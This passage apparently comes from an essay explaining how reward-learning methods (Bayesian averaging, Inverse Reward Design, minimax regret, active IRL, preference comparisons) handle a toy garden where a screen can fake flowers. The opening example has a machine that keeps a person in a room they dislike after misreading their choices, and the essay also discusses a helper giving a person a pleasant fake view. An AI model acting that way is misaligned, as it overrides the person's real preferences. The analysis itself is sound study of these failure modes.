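A small example shows that this doesn't follow. There are two rooms, and at each step the machine can choose the room or let the person choose. The machine sees the person's actions correctly in the first room, but its camera is faulty in the second. The person prefers the first room, and whenever they are in the second they press the button that leads back, but the machine sees them press the button for staying. The person can't go from the first room to the second, so nothing they do in the first room shows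 which they prefer. The machine assumes that its camera works unless it has evidence otherwise, so it concludes that the person likes the second room and keeps them there.

Removing the move that the machine has and the person lacks would not be enough to prevent the problem, because an accident could also bring them to the second room, and the machine only needs to be able to stay there. The problem also does not depend on the faulty camera, which may seem contrived. An automatic system that pressed the wrong button on the person's behalf would produce the same misleading evidence, and so would a person acting under the influence of drugs or propaganda. Waiting for several sources of evidence before trusting what it has learned about a room would help the machine somewhat, though a whole group of rooms might mislead it in the same way.

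In this example the machine has false evidence, whereas the helper in the garden has no evidence about S. Even with perfect cameras, a cooperative learner would not learn R(S) in the two-state garden. If it considers both rewards, it represents its uncertainty about R(S), and what it does next depends on its decision rule.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit

A Bayesian learner starts with probability q that the person has the observation reward and 1 − q that they have the outcome reward. Choices in the two-state garden never change q, because they are equally likely under both rewards. The learner values the screen at 10q and tending at 8, so it puts up the screen only if q is above 0.8.

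The same calculation covers people who care about both, because the screen is then worth 10 times the average value of β. The learner needs a reasonable prior, which it can get from evidence about other people. Survey answers about the experience machine suggest that few people put no weight on reality. If people feel the same way about gardens as they do about whole lives, q would be far below 0.8.

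Without such evidence, one might want a neutral prior, but neutrality is hard to define. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) examines a common choice, which gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1. This prior makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal before anyone has seen any data. The paper constructs priors without this bias and chooses a policy using the average of the rewards that fit the data.

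This is neutral between policies the person could have shown in the old environment. In the garden, the learner also has to be neutral between values of R(S), all of which give the same policy in the old environment. Three priors that seem equally reasonable give the screen different values. If the learner spreads R(S) evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the screen is worth 5. If it spreads R(S) between −1 and 1, to allow for people who hate being fooled, the screen is worth nothing. If it spreads R(S) between 0 and 2, to allow for people who prefer a picture that never wilts, the screen is worth 10 and the learner builds it.

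### Preparing for the worst

An alternative is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed an early version for robots whose designers write the reward themselves. The method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour the designer values in the training environment they had in mind. The written reward therefore doesn't change the relative probability of two possible intentions that favour the same behaviour in training.

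In the main simulation, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to cross dirt and grass to reach a target, and in testing the robot also encounters lava. The weight on lava made no difference in training, so the robot cannot trust it. In another version, the robot has two sensors that always agree in training, as the flowers and the sight of flowers do in the two-state garden, but disagree in testing. In both versions, the robot samples rewards that the designer might have meant and takes the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. It largely avoided the lava and went to the target on which both sensors agreed, while a robot that took the written reward literally often went wrong. The method did less well when the designer had based the reward on a terrain classifier's output.

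In the garden, this rule chooses tending, which is worth 8 under either reward, while the screen may be worth 0. If tending had only a 10 per cent chance of success, it would be worth 1 under either reward, and the rule would still choose it. A person with the observation reward would then lose 9.

The rule's choice also depends on what counts as zero. If we measure everything relative to the screen, tending is worth 8 under the outcome reward and −2 under the observation reward, the screen is worth 0 under both, and the rule chooses the screen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried several reference points, of which the average behaviour in training worked best. In the garden, that reference point also leads to tending, because the two rewards agree about everything that happened in the old garden and it therefore subtracts the same number from both.

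Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot that avoids whatever it can't evaluate will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. A helper in the garden would refuse to plant an unfamiliar flower, even one the person might have loved. They expected a better method to depend on asking the designer follow-up questions.

Lazzati and Metelli's paper on robustness uses minimax regret, a more balanced form of caution. An option's regret under a reward is how far it falls short of the best option under that reward, and the rule chooses the option whose maximum regret across the possible rewards is smallest. Adding a constant to a reward does not change regret, so the rule needs no reference point.

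| Chance that tending succeeds | Largest regret from tending | Largest regret from the screen | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | Tend |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 10% | 9 | 1 | Screen |

Caution therefore does not always favour the outcome reward. When tending will probably fail, the cautious choice under this rule is to give the person a pleasant view, because someone who wanted real flowers would have had little chance of getting them anyway. A Bayesian with q = 0.5 would make the same choices.

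Lazzati and Metelli allow policies that randomise, which lowers the largest regret further. If the helper puts up the screen with probability 0.2, its expected regret is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 under the outcome reward and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 under the observation reward. They call the smallest achievable worst-case regret the uninformativeness of the data for the task. For the choice between a flowering garden and a bare one, the record from the two-state garden has an uninformativeness of zero. For the choice between tending and the screen, it is 1.6, or 2 if the person would object to a helper that decides at random.

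These numbers assume that the person has one of two rewards. The full ambiguity set allows any value of R(S), so the largest regret is infinite for both options. The learner therefore has to limit R(S), and the limits can change which option the rule picks. Suppose again that tending succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If R(S) lies between 0 and 1, the screen has the smaller regret, as in the table. If R(S) can be as low as −1, the screen may be worth −10, so its largest regret rises to 11 and the rule switches to tending. In their paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli similarly object that worst-case methods need a bounded set of rewards, and that it is unclear what bias a particular bound introduces.

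### Choosing where to watch the person

All these rules use only what the learner already knows, but finding out more may be better. With even odds between the two rewards, a helper that tends gets 8. A helper that first learned the person's reward would get 8 half of the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 9, so learning the reward adds 1. The gain is largest, at 1.6, when q is 0.8 and the helper is undecided.

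Delay reduces these gains. If the garden stays bare while the helper finds out, a one-day delay leaves an expected return of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is still better than 8, but a two-day delay leaves only 7.29. With this much discounting, watching the person make dozens of choices would take too long to be worthwhile. If discounting is weaker, it can be worthwhile, and the helper then has to choose which environment to watch the person in.

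*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies a learner that can choose which of a fixed set of environments an expert demonstrates in. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the expert is soft-optimal with a known degree of randomness. The learner takes the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the weights. It then picks the environment where the expert's choices would depend most on parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain.

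The learner measures this by the curvature of the best achievable value, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used to find which changes in the weights leave behaviour unaffected. In the garden, the curvature for the difference between α and β depends on how much the difference between the two features varies across the person's choices. The curvature is therefore zero when only G and B are available. When S is also available and the person moves there with probability p, the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p).

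Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the loss from acting on the learned reward falls roughly as 1/n in every available environment, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The number of environments affects the bound only through the length of the first phase. For an environment outside the set, their Theorem 3.7 adds a bias term that reflects how much good behaviour there depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations do not reduce this bias. If none of the available gardens has a screen, the difference between α and β is one of these parts, and learning it requires adding a garden with a screen to the set.

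The experiments used simulated experts. In one, the learner had ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and saw 100 demonstrations. Choosing among the environments helped considerably when they varied irregularly, but made no difference when all ten revealed the same things about the reward. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after learning from a set that varied irregularly.

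| How the learner chose environments | Worst loss in new environments |
|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.126 |
| Active choice after a first phase of taking turns | 0.136 |
| An earlier method of designing environments | 0.165 |
| Taking turns throughout | 0.196 |
| One environment only | 0.244 |

The proofs rely on the first phase, but the learner did better without it. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may begin by picking environments that cover what is still unknown, which would make a separate first phase unnecessary.

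In another experiment, the learner chose among 100 mazes with three goal squares. When it chose actively from the start, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner taking turns did after 100. It often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the ordinary squares had the same reward.

The garden's counterpart to the unsolvable maze is a choice between only S and B, where the person cannot have real flowers. How often they choose S then shows the value of β directly, and subtracting β from the sum α + β found in the old garden gives α. This requires the learner's list of features to include the flowers and the sight of flowers separately. With a single "flowers" feature, the method would have only one weight to estimate and could not distinguish the two, whatever the demonstrations.

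### Asking the person to compare

Asking a person to compare behaviours is quicker than watching them act. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, a person compares two fragments of behaviour, each a short sequence of states and actions, and usually prefers the one with the higher return. The closer the returns, the more often the person picks the worse fragment. Theorem 3.8 shows that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, if the observer knows how random the answers are. The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the return is zero. If the person prefers the transition with probability P, its reward is log(P/(1 − P)), in units of the person's randomness. Comparisons can therefore determine even the zero point of the reward, which cannot be determined from choices between gardens.

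Comparisons of possible fragments do not determine the reward of impossible transitions. They therefore can't determine the reward for the screen if it is attached to moving into S and the old garden offers no such move. A reward for being in S is easier to learn, because a possible fragment may start in S and stay there, even if nobody could have reached S from the old garden. But someone has to think of including such a fragment, because comparisons taken from the existing record leave R(S) as undetermined as the demonstrations did.

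The question also has to describe S in words, because pictures of G and S would look identical and the person could only guess what each one shows. The helper should say that one garden is real and the other is a screen in front of bare soil.

The helper can also ask directly whether the person would prefer tending, with its 80 per cent chance of real flowers, or the screen. With the person's randomness set to 1, someone with the outcome reward chooses tending 99.97 per cent of the time, because the returns differ by 8, while someone with the observation reward chooses the screen 88 per cent of the time, because the returns differ by 2. If the helper starts with even odds, an answer of tending lowers q to about 0.11, and an answer of the screen raises it almost to 1. A single immediate answer raises the expected return from 8 to about 8.88, close to the 9 that perfect knowledge would give.

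Real answers are less reliable than this model implies. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and people asked about the experience machine often rejected the scenario. Someone who wants real flowers may choose the screen because they think the helper means a greenhouse window. If the helper starts from even odds and gets one answer in favour of the screen, it should put the screen up only if fewer than about 22 per cent of people with the outcome reward would give that answer by mistake. If it expects more mistakes than that, it should ask again in different words, or lend the person a screen for an afternoon before making the choice permanent.
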